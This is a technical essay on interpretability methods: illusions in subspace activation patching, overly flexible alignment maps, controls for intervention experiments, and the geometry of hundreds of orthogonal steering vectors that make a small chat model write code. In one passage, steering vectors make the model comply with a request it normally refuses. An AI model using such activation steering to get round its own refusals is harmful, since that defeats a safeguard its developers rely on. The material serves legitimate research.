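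In a larger layer, this can make patches along several dissimilar directions succeed. Suppose the layer has two disconnected units and two dormant ones, and the output is the sum of the dormant ones. The activation goes from (−1, −1, 0, 0) on one kind of prompt to (1, 1, 0, 0) on the other. Patching along either $(1, 0, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ or $(0, 1, 0, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ gives an output of 1. The directions are orthogonal and both patches succeed, but the network uses neither direction to produce its normal output.

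### The same effect in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the right name came first or second, and the name movers in later layers use the signal. Wang and colleagues had found that the MLP in layer 8, which lies between these two groups of heads, contributes very little.

Makelov and colleagues looked for a direction for the signal using distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to learn a direction along which patching makes the model behave as a proposed algorithm predicts. They ran DAS on the MLP's 3,072 neurons and, for comparison, on the residual stream after layer 8. The MLP's output has only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its neurons' activations have no effect on later layers.

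The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A value of 100% means the patch removed the preference, and a larger value means the patch reversed it on average.

| What they patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
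| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, removing the part of the direction that doesn't affect later layers eliminates most of the effect, and copying the whole activation slightly strengthens the right answer. Every direction in the residual stream is connected to some later component, so there the researchers removed the part that doesn't affect where three name movers attend. Neither this removal nor copying the whole activation made much difference.

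Makelov and colleagues also repeated the search on an MLP with random weights and added the change caused by the patch to the real layer's output. The direction they found had an even larger effect than the one from the trained MLP. Success therefore did not require the MLP to have learned anything about the task, and seems to depend mostly on the MLP's position between components that send and receive the signal.

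### The reply from the developers of DAS

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that these directions reveal real facts about the network's geometry, and that a test based on removing the disconnected part can rule out good explanations.

Their main example is a toy network from the original paper. It takes a number $x$, computes the hidden activation $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs twice the second unit plus the third, so it returns $x$. Makelov and colleagues call the third unit's direction faithful and the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ illusory. Patching along either direction from a run with $x = 5$ into a run with $x = 1$ changes the output from 1 to 5. Wu and colleagues then remove the disconnected part of the faithful direction, which leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Patching with this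 remainder raises the output only to 1.8, which is 20% of the intended change, so the faithful direction fails the test.

This result depends on the length of the remainder, which is about 0.45. Patching normally uses a direction of length 1, and rescaling the remainder to that length restores the output of 5. But rescaling also makes the illusory direction give 5, because the output depends on only one direction and both remainders lie along it. Both directions therefore fail the test without rescaling and pass with it, so the toy network is a poor guide to whether the test works in a real MLP, whose output has hundreds of dimensions.

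Wu and colleagues also question whether the patch in GPT-2's MLP succeeded. It made the model predict the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. They point out that if an intervention lowers the probability of the right answer from 50.5% to 50.25%, the logit difference falls by about half but the model still gives the same answer. Makelov and colleagues had defended using the logit difference because several components usually share a signal, so one component can matter without changing the answer on its own. Both points are reasonable, and researchers should report both the change in logit difference and how often the answer changes.

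A second experiment in the original paper is more open to criticism. Makelov and colleagues learned a direction for each pair of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction only has to produce the source prompt's answer and would probably not work for other facts. The IOI experiment avoids this problem because its test sentences used new names, objects, places and templates.

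### What remains in dispute

Both sides agree that the patches change the output and that such directions are probably common, but they disagree about how to describe the layer. In the two-dimensional example, one could say that the layer plays no part in the task, or that it contains two active directions whose effects, 1 and −1, cancel. Both descriptions predict the same result for every patch in the table.

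Makelov and colleagues acknowledge the second description but consider it less likely. They argue that it would be surprising for a network to learn almost exact cancellation. Their reasoning also predicts such directions in every MLP between two components that communicate. The experiment with random weights supports them, since an untrained MLP could not have learned a cancelling pair. However, they concede that rotating the toy network's axes makes the illusory direction look faithful, so their preferred description depends on treating MLPs and attention heads as meaningful units.

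Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, propose comparing a learned patch with a patch of the whole activation, which can avoid much of this dispute. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of patching orthogonal parts of an activation add up to the effect of patching all of it. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts together push the output in the opposite direction.

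Tanyel and Ayvaz found that this is common. In six small models, directions learned with DAS had a significantly larger effect than copying the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. This was largely due to the training objective. At the last state before the output, copying the whole activation has exactly the same effect as changing the whole prompt. Directions trained to make the desired answer as likely as possible typically had 1.64 to 3.00 times that effect, depending on the model. Directions trained instead to match the effect of changing the prompt had a typical error of 3%.

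A direction that has a larger effect than the whole activation may still be related to the network's normal computation. Even the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful had a larger effect than the whole activation (140.7% versus 123.6%). It is more worrying when a learned direction has an effect where the whole activation has none. Tanyel and Ayvaz found 4,300 sites where the learned direction had an effect but the whole activation had no significant positive effect, even in combination with another part of the sentence. The learned directions' effects at these sites were mostly small, with a median of 4% of the effect of changing the whole prompt.

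The choice between the two descriptions may not matter much to someone with several successful patches. If copying the whole activation at a site from one prompt to the other has no effect, the site's normal activity makes no net contribution to the difference in output between the two prompts. Successful patches along several learned directions there then cannot show that the network uses that site to distribute the behaviour.

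### Maps that can fit almost any algorithm

DAS can only rotate the activations and swap some of the resulting coordinates. A more flexible method could bend and stretch the space of activations before the swap. Researchers call the function that transforms the activations an alignment map, because it matches parts of the network to variables in a proposed algorithm. They usually judge it by interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of swaps after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts.

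Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that with no limit on the map's complexity, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that performs it. The proof assumes, among other things, that each layer preserves all the information about the input and can be set to produce any output. Roughly, a sufficiently complex map can identify the input from the activations and work out the value of the algorithm's variable. It can then choose new activations that produce whatever output the algorithm requires, so the map performs the computation that the researcher wanted to find in the network.

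Sutter and colleagues also show that gradient descent can find such maps in practice. One task was to decide whether two pairs of items are either both matched or both mismatched. With the most complex map they tried, a small network with random weights reached more than 80% accuracy under the swaps. On the IOI task, untrained language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters reached 100%.

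Linear maps gave more informative results. In the largest of these models, their accuracy stayed low early in training and rose roughly as the model learned the task. But they sometimes scored higher than the model, which suggests that even a linear map can learn some of the task. Sutter and colleagues see the difference as intuitive support for linear maps, but say they cannot justify the preference formally.

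The complex maps also failed on test sentences with names absent from training. So they had learned something about particular names instead of a general way to manipulate the model's representation of who receives the object. An ordinary test set, with new sentences but familiar names, had not revealed this.

Restricting the search does not guarantee a unique answer. In networks small enough to check every set of neurons, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, 2025) found single algorithms that perfectly matched several different sets. Flexible maps can therefore explain some cases where several answers succeed, but not all. Masks trained to select a circuit raise a similar concern because they also come from an optimised search.

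### Controls to run before counting successes

| Control | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|
| Random interventions of equal size | Almost any change of this size produces the result |
| Values from other prompts of the same kind | The components supply a general signal that is unrelated to the content |
| Held-out prompts | The search fitted details of the training prompts |
| The same search on an untrained network | The search can produce the behaviour without a learned mechanism |
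| A patch of the whole activation | The learned direction has an effect that the layer's normal activity does not |
| A check of the activations' normal range | The result depends on states that the network does not normally reach |

"Equal size" means different things for different interventions. Random neurons should come from the same layers and in the same numbers as the selected ones, and random steering vectors should have the same length as the successful ones. If none of $n$ independent random trials succeeds, the true success rate could be as high as about $3/n$ at 95% confidence, so ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 trials without a success.

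The most useful control for ablations is to replace activations with their values from other prompts that have the same format but differ in the content under study, such as questions about different capitals. If the behaviour survives, the components may still be necessary, but there is no evidence that they carry that content. If the behaviour fails, the content probably matters, although the mismatched values may also be disrupting something else, as they did in Yavuz's two-step questions.

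Held-out prompts should differ from the training prompts in whatever the search could have memorised, which for Sutter and colleagues was the names. Testing on held-out prompts is a weak control against the subspace patching illusion, because a route that the network does not normally use can still work on every prompt. The patch in GPT-2's MLP, for example, worked on new names and templates. Similarly, Tanyel and Ayvaz found that learned directions had a larger effect on held-out prompts than changing the whole prompt did in 223 of the 224 combinations of model and task where a larger effect was possible.

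The untrained-network control has two useful versions. Randomising the whole network tests whether the search can produce the behaviour in a network that has learned nothing. This would have revealed the problem with the complex alignment maps. Randomising one layer and leaving the rest of the network trained tests whether that layer's own weights matter, and Makelov and colleagues used this version to show that the MLP's did not. In both versions, the researcher should rerun the search with the same budget. The old intervention would almost certainly fail on the new weights, and its failure would not be evidence of how flexible the search is.

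The researcher checks the range by recording the activations on many ordinary prompts and comparing them with the activations after the intervention. In Yavuz's first experiment, the selected neurons' activations varied so little between questions that setting them to zero moved them about 21 typical deviations from normal. In the two-dimensional example, the patch set $y$ to 1, although it is otherwise 0 on every prompt. Makelov and colleagues saw a similar change in GPT-2. The MLP's output along a direction that the name movers read normally differed only weakly between the two orders of the names, but it differed strongly after the patch.

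Checking one unit at a time can miss unusual combinations. If two units are always equal, either (0, 0) or (1, 1), then (1, 0) is normal for each unit but never occurs in the unmodified network. The researcher should therefore also compare whole activations, for example by measuring the distance to the nearest activation from an ordinary prompt. An unusual activation does not prove that an intervention is degenerate, since a strong steering vector can push activations outside the normal range and still act through the route the model normally uses. But if the effect disappears when the researcher reduces the intervention until the activations return to their normal range, the intervention's success is poor evidence about how the unmodified network works.

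## How many orthogonal steering vectors one direction allows

In the bottleneck example, the orthogonal vectors (2, 0) and (0, 2) both work because each has a component along the one direction that later layers read. How many orthogonal vectors can work this way depends on how large a component each one needs. The hundreds of vectors that make a chat model write code are a good case for working this out.

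### The search for orthogonal code vectors

A researcher found these vectors in 2024 in Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, a small open model whose residual stream has 2,048 dimensions. The first came from MELBO, a method that finds steering vectors without labelled examples. It fixes a vector's norm (its length) and searches for the direction that most changes the activations at a later layer. The researcher added vectors at layer 8 and measured the change at layer 16. One vector of norm 7 made the model reply in Python.

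The researcher then looked for other vectors with the same effect:

1. Add the first vector at layer 8 and record the average activation at layer 16 over the tokens of a prompt.
2. Use gradient descent to adjust a new vector until it reproduces that average as closely as possible.
3. After each step, subtract any part of the new vector that lies along the first vector or any other vector already found.
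4. Repeat with another new vector.

A space of 2,048 dimensions can contain at most 2,048 mutually orthogonal vectors. The search produced 1,558 before the new vectors shrank to almost nothing, and more than 800 of them made the model write code. The main test prompt was a request that the model normally refuses, but with most of the successful vectors it wrote a Python class named after the subject of the request. With a few, it used another language, such as JavaScript. The effect became less reliable from about the 890th vector. Most vectors after about the 1,030th made the model either comply in ordinary prose or refuse, and most after about the 1,300th made it refuse.

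The success test was lenient. The researcher judged the outputs mainly by reading them, and several of the published samples are not valid code. A comparison of next-token probabilities gave similar results, with almost no difference from the first vector until about the 700th, but it covered only one position in one prompt.

The later vectors are also longer than the first, with a norm of about 20 instead of 7. When the researcher shortened some of them to 7, the model refused as usual.

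### Redundant features or adversarial vectors

The researcher offered two hypotheses and was not satisfied with either. One is that the model has redundant features for code. A model that stores more features than it has dimensions cannot keep them all orthogonal, so they interfere. Code is a common feature that has to combine with many others, so the model might keep several orthogonal versions of it and use whichever interferes least.

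This hypothesis predicts that common features have more successful vectors than rare ones. Searches from three other starting vectors seemed to support it only until the researcher looked at more outputs. The next-token comparison had suggested many successful vectors for complying with requests that the model normally refuses, but fewer for replying as an alien species or writing science problems. After looking at more outputs, the researcher concluded that the alien and science searches had produced about 800 each too. The researcher also doubted that a model would need 800 versions of one feature.

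The other hypothesis is that the vectors are adversarial, meaning the search found ways to push the model into states it does not normally reach. Their large norms support this, although the search had no penalty for length. The researcher gave two reasons to doubt it. The number of successful vectors seemed to differ between behaviours, but the revised counts undermine this reason. The code vectors also worked on other prompts, which is weak evidence because the patch in GPT-2's MLP also worked on new prompts. A more direct test, which the researcher proposed but did not report running, is to let the model write code normally and check whether any of the vectors are strongly present in its activations.

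### How much of one direction 800 vectors can share

Readers of the write-up suggested a third explanation. The model may have a single direction for code, $d$, and each successful vector may have a small component along it.

Suppose $n$ orthogonal vectors of length 1 each have a cosine similarity of at least $c$ with $d$, where $c$ is positive and $d$ also has length 1. Add the vectors together.

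1. Each vector contributes at least $c$ along $d$, so the sum has a component of at least $nc$ along $d$.
2. The vectors are orthogonal, so by Pythagoras's theorem the sum has length $\sqrt{n}$.
3. A vector's component along any direction cannot exceed its length, so $nc \le \sqrt{n}$.

Rearranging gives

$$n \le \frac{1}{c^2}$$

| Cosine with $d$ | Most orthogonal vectors | Component along $d$ at norm 20 |
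|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 11 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 2 |
| 0.035 | 816 | 0.7 |

For exactly 800 vectors, the limit on $c$ is $1/\sqrt{800}$, or 0.0354, which is a component of 0.71 at norm 20. The first vector is shorter, but this hardly matters. The squared cosines of $d$ with a set of orthogonal vectors add up to at most 1, a result known as Bessel's inequality. If one vector has norm 7, the other 799 have norm 20, and all have the same component $t$ along $d$, then

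$$t^2\left(\frac{1}{49} + \frac{799}{400}\right) \le 1$$

so $t$ is at most 0.70.

A single direction $d$ could therefore account for all 800 vectors, but only if a very small movement along it is enough. A vector of norm 20 with a component of 0.71 along $d$ has a remainder of norm 19.99 orthogonal to $d$. In the simplest version of this account, the remainder has no effect.

### What a single direction predicts

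In that version, the model writes code whenever the component along $d$ reaches a threshold. Since all 800 vectors work, the threshold is at most about 0.7. A vector that points exactly along $d$ should then produce code at a norm of about 0.7, a tenth of the norm of the first vector. Nobody appears to have published this test.

Random vectors should also work fairly often. The component of a random vector of norm 20 along $d$ follows a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of $20/\sqrt{2048}$, or 0.44. A component of 0.71 is 1.6 standard deviations above zero, and about 5% of random vectors exceed that. If the threshold is lower than 0.71, more of them will exceed it. The researcher did not report trying random vectors of this norm. If 300 such vectors all failed to produce code, that would rule out the simplest version.

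The number of successful vectors also depends on the starting vector. If the first vector has a cosine of $a$ with $d$, the squared cosines of all the others sum to at most $1 - a^2$. With $c$ at 0.0354, this allows up to 152 more vectors if $a$ is 0.9, but only 15 if $a$ is 0.99. One reader suggested starting from a vector computed from labelled examples of code and prose, which is probably closer to $d$ and so should leave fewer successful vectors to find. This test needs a cap on the norm, because a longer vector can make up for a smaller cosine. Similar reasoning applies when researchers train a series of probes, each orthogonal to the previous ones.

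### Vectors that are only nearly orthogonal

Researchers often report that their vectors have cosine similarities near zero, not exactly zero. If no pair of vectors has a cosine above $\varepsilon$, the squared length of their sum is at most $n + n(n-1)\varepsilon$, and the same argument gives

$$n \le \frac{1-\varepsilon}{c^2-\varepsilon}$$

as long as $\varepsilon$ is smaller than $c^2$. With $c = 0.3$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, at most 12 vectors fit, compared with 11 when they are exactly orthogonal.

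A reader of the original write-up derived a bound of 23 for the same values, which is correct but nearly twice as high as necessary. The squared length of a sum includes the product of each pair of vectors twice, and the reader's proof counted it only once. A result in *There are exponentially many vectors with small inner product* limits the number of unit vectors whose pairwise inner products are all $-\varepsilon$ or lower to $1/\varepsilon + 1$. Subtracting the vectors' components along $d$ and rescaling the remainders to length 1 gives vectors whose pairwise inner products must all be −0.088 or lower, so the limit is again 12. The missing factor of 2 also explains why the discussion put the largest shared cosine for 800 vectors at 0.05. The correct value is 0.035, which lowers the predicted norm of a vector along $d$ from 1.0 to 0.7.

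Small departures from orthogonality matter much more when $c$ is small. For $c = 0.035$, $c^2$ is about 0.0012, so pairwise cosines of 0.002 are enough to remove the limit. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (2025) notes that a space of $n$ dimensions has at most $n$ exactly orthogonal directions, but allows far more if the inner products only need to be close to zero. In 2,048 dimensions, the construction in *There are exponentially many vectors with small inner product* guarantees about $10^{20}$ vectors with pairwise cosines of 0.3 or less.

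If a thousand vectors each have a cosine of 0.3 with $d$ and are otherwise random, their cosines with one another will be about 0.09. A researcher who looked only at these pairwise values might call the vectors dissimilar, even though they all have a substantial component along $d$.

### Averages of the code vectors

The researcher also tested averages of the code vectors. On the request that the model normally refuses, the average of the first two generated vectors sometimes produced code, sometimes a refusal and sometimes a mixture. The average of the first three made the model comply in ordinary prose, and the average of the first twenty made it refuse.

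If a vector only needed a large enough component along $d$ to produce code, every one of these averages should have produced it. When twenty vectors each have a component of at least 0.7 along $d$, so does their average. Their parts orthogonal to $d$ mostly cancel, falling from a norm of about 20 to about 4.4, so the average points more directly along $d$ than any of the individual vectors. The reader who had proposed a single direction acknowledged that the failed averages contradicted this account and suggested that something nonlinear was happening.

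Another reader noticed that the average is also shorter than the individual vectors. The average of $n$ orthogonal vectors of norm 20 has norm $20/\sqrt{n}$, which is 14.1 for two vectors, 11.5 for three and 4.5 for twenty. The individual vectors fail at norm 7, so an average of norm 4.5 might fail for the same reason. The reader suggested multiplying the average by $\sqrt{n}$ to bring its norm back to 20. The researcher tried this, and the model wrote code again. Results for the other behaviours were less consistent. For example, the rescaled science vectors sometimes produced science problems and sometimes made the model comply with the request.

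The table gives the results for code, with the largest components along $d$ that the bound allows.

| Vector | Norm | Component along $d$ | Code? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One later vector | 20 | 0.71 | Yes |
| The same vector, shortened | 7 | 0.25 | No |
| Average of 20 vectors | 4.5 | 0.71 | No |
| Average of 20 vectors, rescaled | 20 | 3.16 | Yes |

A single direction is consistent with the rescaled average's success but does not explain why the plain average failed. The first and third rows have the same component along $d$ but different results. Smaller components would not remove the conflict, because the average of numbers above a threshold is also above it. The norm does match the result in every row.

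Each of the twenty vectors contributes a norm of only 4.5 to the rescaled average, which is too short to work alone, so their effects must combine before the model settles on code or refusal. This also counts against one reader's suggestion that the vectors are separate triggers, where each might stand for a different token common in code and producing any of these tokens leads the model to continue in code.

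### A curved boundary fits the averages better

A threshold along one direction divides the space of vectors with a flat boundary. Suppose that (20, 0) and (0, 20) both produce code. If the boundary is the line $x + y = 20$, their average (10, 10) lies on it and should work equally well. If vectors instead work when they lie outside a circle of radius 18 around the origin, the average fails because its norm is only 14.1, but rescaling it to (14.1, 14.1) raises the norm to 20 and makes it work. The researcher's results look like what a circular boundary would produce.

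Language models have regions in which small changes to an activation make little difference to the output. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) moved an activation gradually from its value on one prompt to its value on an unrelated prompt. The output typically changed little at first, jumped near the middle and then levelled off. In models with random weights it changed at a nearly constant rate, so training produces the jumps. Most of the experiments changed activations after the first layer, but a smoother jump was still visible after layer 7 of Qwen2-1.5B, a close relative of the model in the code experiment. An average vector with norm 4.5 may therefore be too short to move the activation out of the region in which the model refuses.

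Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, measured the shape of such boundaries. They pushed activations along pairs of directions, and along mixtures of the two, until the change in a late layer passed a set level. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the distances needed along each direction alone, a mixture with components $x_1$ and $x_2$ reaches the boundary approximately when

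$$\left(\frac{x_1}{r_1}\right)^p + \left(\frac{x_2}{r_2}\right)^p = 1$$

With $p = 2$, the boundary is an ellipse, or a circle if the two distances are equal. With a larger $p$, mixtures of the two directions have to go further than either direction alone. The median $p$ was 2.30 for directions computed from contrasting prompts, such as male and female versions of a sentence, 2.16 for MELBO directions and 2.02 for random ones. The evidence that $p$ exceeds 2 is weaker for the MELBO directions, whose mean $p$ had a 95% confidence interval from 2.01 to 2.42.

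If the same formula holds for twenty orthogonal vectors that each work at norm $r$ or above, an equal mixture of them needs a norm of $r \times 20^{1/2 - 1/p}$. The code vectors fail at norm 7 and work at norm 20, so $r$ is between the two.

| Boundary | Norm an equal mixture of 20 vectors needs |
|---|---|
| Flat (one shared direction) | 1.6 to 4.5 |
| $p = 2$ | 7 to 20 |
| $p = 2.2$ | 8 to 23 |
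| A separate threshold for each vector | 31 to 89 |

The mixture failed at norm 4.5 and worked at norm 20. This rules out a separate threshold for each vector and is evidence against a flat boundary, but it is compatible with $p$ at or slightly above 2. The calculation is only a rough guide, because Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim studied pairs of directions in other models and measured the overall change in activations rather than any particular behaviour.

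Reversing half of the twenty vectors before adding them could separate the effect of length from that of a shared direction. With the sum rescaled to norm 20, its length would be the same as before, but the components along $d$ would approximately cancel. If the model still wrote code, a shared direction would not be necessary. If it stopped, that would be evidence for a shared direction, although reversing a vector could also change the effect of the part not along $d$.

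A shared direction may also work together with the rest of a steering vector. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) split steering vectors into one part along the difference between the model's activations on a prompt with and without an instruction to express a concept, and another part at right angles to that difference. When they shrank the second part and kept the first, the concept appeared only under stronger steering, but the text also stayed coherent up to higher strengths. Averaging the code vectors similarly keeps any shared component and shrinks the rest. The part at right angles may help because it contains information about the concept that the estimated direction misses.

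In other cases the remainder seems to matter little. Venkatesh and Kurapath added random vectors of length 1 at right angles to a steering vector and found negligible differences in most of their comparisons. But the remainders of the code vectors are about twenty times as long, so this result may not apply to them.

### What layer normalisation could add

Layer normalisation, which one reader asked about, cannot make the simplest account fit the results, because dividing the residual stream by its norm should favour the average over a single code vector. Suppose the original activation has norm 30 and is at right angles to the vectors. Adding one code vector raises the norm to 36.1, while adding the average of twenty raises it only to 30.3. After division, the component of 0.71 along $d$ becomes 0.020 for the single vector and 0.023 for the average.

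But the longer vector also weakens the signals already in the stream. In this example, they fall to 83% of their normal strength with a single code vector and only to 99% with the average. If the model refuses only when some signal exceeds a fixed level, a long vector could push that signal below the level, and the small push towards code would then determine the output. Random vectors of norm 20 are a useful control here too, since they should weaken refusal by about the same amount.

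The effect of a steering vector therefore depends on how its norm compares with the norm of the activation it changes. A vector of norm 20 at right angles to an activation of norm 30 turns it by 34 degrees, but it turns an activation of norm 200 by less than 6. This angle probably matters more for the content than the resulting norm does. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, trained probes for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity in seven models. Probes given only the direction of the activations did almost as well as probes given the full activations, while probes given only the norm were close to chance. The norm did affect fluency. At the strongest steering setting, making the norm of the activations 20% larger than normal gave better predictions of ordinary text than keeping it fixed.

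### What the count of vectors establishes

The 800 vectors show that there are at least 800 independent ways to push the model into writing code from layer 8. This doesn't mean the model has 800 representations of code, because the search selected for vectors with the same effect at layer 16, and another reader's measurements confirmed that their effects there are very similar. But the failed averages are a reason not to conclude that the model has just one linear direction for code.

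The count also depends on the vectors' norm. If the threshold along a single direction is $t$ and the vectors have norm $r$, at most $(r/t)^2$ orthogonal vectors can work. With $t$ at 0.71, the limit is 200 vectors at norm 10, 800 at norm 20 and all 2,048 at norm 32, though the representation is the same. A count of orthogonal vectors means little unless the researcher also reports their norms, in absolute terms and relative to the activations.

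Researchers should also test each vector over a range of strengths, not just one. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports that one vector of norm 10.6 still worked at three times its original strength, while another of norm 28.5 made the output collapse. For a third vector, moderate strengths made performance worse, but higher ones produced a new, stable behaviour. Gao and colleagues summarise such a test by measuring how quickly the success rate rises with strength and dividing by the vector's norm, to make vectors of different lengths easier to compare.

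The same range of strengths is useful for sums of the vectors. In the code experiment, the average of two vectors, with norm 14.1, worked some of the time, and the average of three, with norm 11.5, did not produce code. If length explains these results, single vectors should also start to fail at a norm of roughly 12 to 14, but the researcher tested them only at their full norm and at 7.

Besides the number of successful vectors, the most informative number to report is the norm of the shortest vector that produces the behaviour. A researcher can look for this vector by penalising length in the search, and by testing the average of all the successful vectors at several strengths. If a vector of norm 0.7 made the model write code, a single direction would explain all 800 orthogonal vectors of norm 20 well. If nothing shorter than the original norm of 7 worked, a threshold along one direction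 could account for at most eight of them.

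## Comparing what different vectors do later in the network

The code vectors are orthogonal at layer 8, where the researcher added them, but later layers may turn them into nearly the same change in activations. To find out, a researcher has to compare the activations each vector produces in those later layers.

### Differences that later layers ignore

When a steering vector changes an activation $h$ only slightly, the network's response is approximately linear:

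$$o(h + \alpha v) \approx o(h) + \alpha J v$$

where $o$ is the output, such as the logits or the activations of a later layer. $J$ is the Jacobian, a matrix whose entries give the change in each output per unit change in each activation. The vectors that $J$ maps to zero make up its null space. Two steering vectors that differ by a vector in the null space have the same first-order effect, however small their cosine similarity.

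Suppose a layer has three activations, the output is a single score for writing code, and $J = (2, 1, 0)$.

| Steering vector | Cosine with (1, 0, 0) | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 2 |
| (0, 2, 0) | 0 | 2 |
| (1, 0, 5) | 0.20 | 2 |
| (−1, 4, 0) | −0.24 | 2 |
| (1, −2, 0) | 0.45 | 0 |

The first four vectors raise the score equally. The fifth has no effect, even though it is more similar to (1, 0, 0) than the other three successful vectors are. In real models too, vectors can be similar to each other without affecting the behaviour. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) computed vectors for the same behaviour from different datasets. In Qwen-3.5 9B, the cosine similarities between these vectors were 0.30 to 0.64, but steering with them had no effect on the behaviour.

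The null space also depends on the prompt, because $J$ does. If $J$ is $(2, 0, 1)$ on a second prompt, the first four vectors change the score by 2, 0, 7 and −2. Two vectors have the same effect on both prompts only if they differ by a multiple of (1, −2, −2). Adding (1, −2, −2) may change the score on a third prompt, and then no two different vectors have the same effect on all three.

The approximation also fails for large changes. If several vectors have the same $Jv$, so does their average, but the average of twenty code vectors did not produce code. $J$ at the unsteered activation therefore can't fully explain the effects of those vectors.

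### Testing whether steering vectors are interchangeable

Venkatesh and Kurapath state the null-space argument as a proposition. They claim that for any steering vector, infinitely many others that are not multiples of it have the same effect on the output, for every prompt and strength. If they are right, testing outputs could never identify one of these vectors as the direction the model uses.

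Their proof shows less than this, because it adds a vector from the null space of $J$ for one prompt, while equivalence on every prompt requires a vector in the null space of every prompt's $J$. There may be no such nonzero vector, as in the example with three prompts. Even a single $J$ may have only the zero vector in its null space, since $J$ can have rank 4,000 at the sizes the paper gives as typical, about 4,000 activations and 50,000 logits. Venkatesh and Kurapath reply that its effective rank is probably much lower because outputs respond strongly to only a few directions. That is plausible, but it implies vectors with nearly the same effect, not exactly the same.

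In a second argument, they transform a layer's activations and adjust the next layer's weights to compensate, so that a different vector produces the same steering effect. They acknowledge that this does not give a researcher a second working vector in a model whose weights are fixed.

Their experiments cover five traits and two models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They added random orthogonal vectors of length 1 to a steering vector $v$ and scored the text for the trait with and without the addition. Most of the differences were below 0.2 standard deviations, the conventional limit for a negligible effect.

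How surprising this is depends on the length of $v$, which the paper does not report. The cosine similarity between the original and the altered vector is

$$\frac{\lVert v \rVert}{\sqrt{\lVert v \rVert^2 + 1}}$$

If $v$ has norm 1, this is 0.71. At norm 7, the norm of the first code vector, it is 0.99, and the two vectors are almost the same. In either case the altered vector still contains all of $v$, so the experiment can show that a particular addition is harmless, but not that a wholly different vector would work.

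There is also little evidence that $v$ itself worked. Two vectors that both do nothing would have the same scores, so the experiment needs a comparison with the unsteered model, but the text gives no trait scores for that model. In an earlier version of the paper, which tested three traits, Venkatesh and Kurapath also steered with the random vector alone. Its scores were 96% to 102% of those for $v$, which they interpret as equal effectiveness. But a vector in the null space should have no effect, and a random vector is unlikely to make text more formal, more polite and funnier. The simpler explanation is that the scores mostly reflect what the models would have written without steering.

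The earlier version also predicted a high correlation between the scores under the two vectors. The measured correlations were between about 0 and 0.41, though random variation in the generated text would lower them. An appendix in the current version reports that a random orthogonal vector of the same length as $v$ changed the logits 54% to 105% as much as $v$ did. If such vectors were mostly in the null space, these percentages would be close to zero.

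In one result, two clearly different vectors for sentiment, with a cosine similarity of −0.54, had similar effects. Even these could share a useful component. By the argument that limited the number of code vectors, two vectors of length 1 with a cosine of $c$ can each have a component of at most $\sqrt{(1+c)/2}$ along a common direction, which is 0.48 here. The result also needs an unsteered baseline before it can count as two successful interventions.

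The null-space argument remains plausible, but the experiments add little support for it because they do not measure $J$'s null space or show that the steering succeeded.

### Finding the rank of the later changes

A researcher can avoid relying on $J$ by measuring what each vector does to later activations at the strength at which it works:

1. Take prompts that played no part in finding the vectors. Run the model without steering and record the activation at a later layer, at the last token of the prompt.
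2. Run the model again with each vector, and subtract the unsteered activation to get the change $\delta_i$ that vector $i$ causes.
3. Scale each change to length 1 and stack the changes as the rows of a matrix.
4. Find the rank of the matrix, which is the number of independent directions among its rows.

Measured changes always differ slightly, so the exact rank is usually as high as the number of vectors allows. It is more useful to look at the matrix's singular values, $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \ldots$, whose squares give how much of the changes' total squared length lies along each of a set of orthogonal directions. One common summary is the effective rank,

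$$\frac{\left(\sum_i \sigma_i^2\right)^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^4}$$

which is 1 if all the changes lie along one direction and $n$ if $n$ changes are all orthogonal. If every pair of changes has the same cosine similarity $c$, it equals $n/(1 + (n-1)c^2)$. For ten vectors, this gives:

| Cosine between later changes | Share along the main direction | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10 |
| 0.25 | 33% | 6.4 |
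| 0.52 | 57% | 2.9 |
| 0.87 | 88% | 1.3 |
| 1 | 100% | 1 |

An effective rank near 1 means the vectors have one shared effect at that layer. A higher rank means they have several effects, some of which may not matter for the behaviour. Suppose the vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0) and (1, 0, 5) cause later changes of (2, 0), (2, 0) and (2, 5), and the code score depends only on the first number in each change. The changes have rank 2, although all three vectors produce code in the same way. The researcher can check for this by removing the shared part of each change and testing whether the behaviour persists.

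Subtracting the unsteered activation is essential. If that activation has norm 30 and two vectors cause changes of norm 10 that are orthogonal to it and to each other, the steered activations have a cosine similarity of 0.90 even though the changes have a cosine similarity of 0. Measuring before the model starts its reply also matters. Once one steered model has written code and another has written prose, their activations differ partly because they are processing different text.

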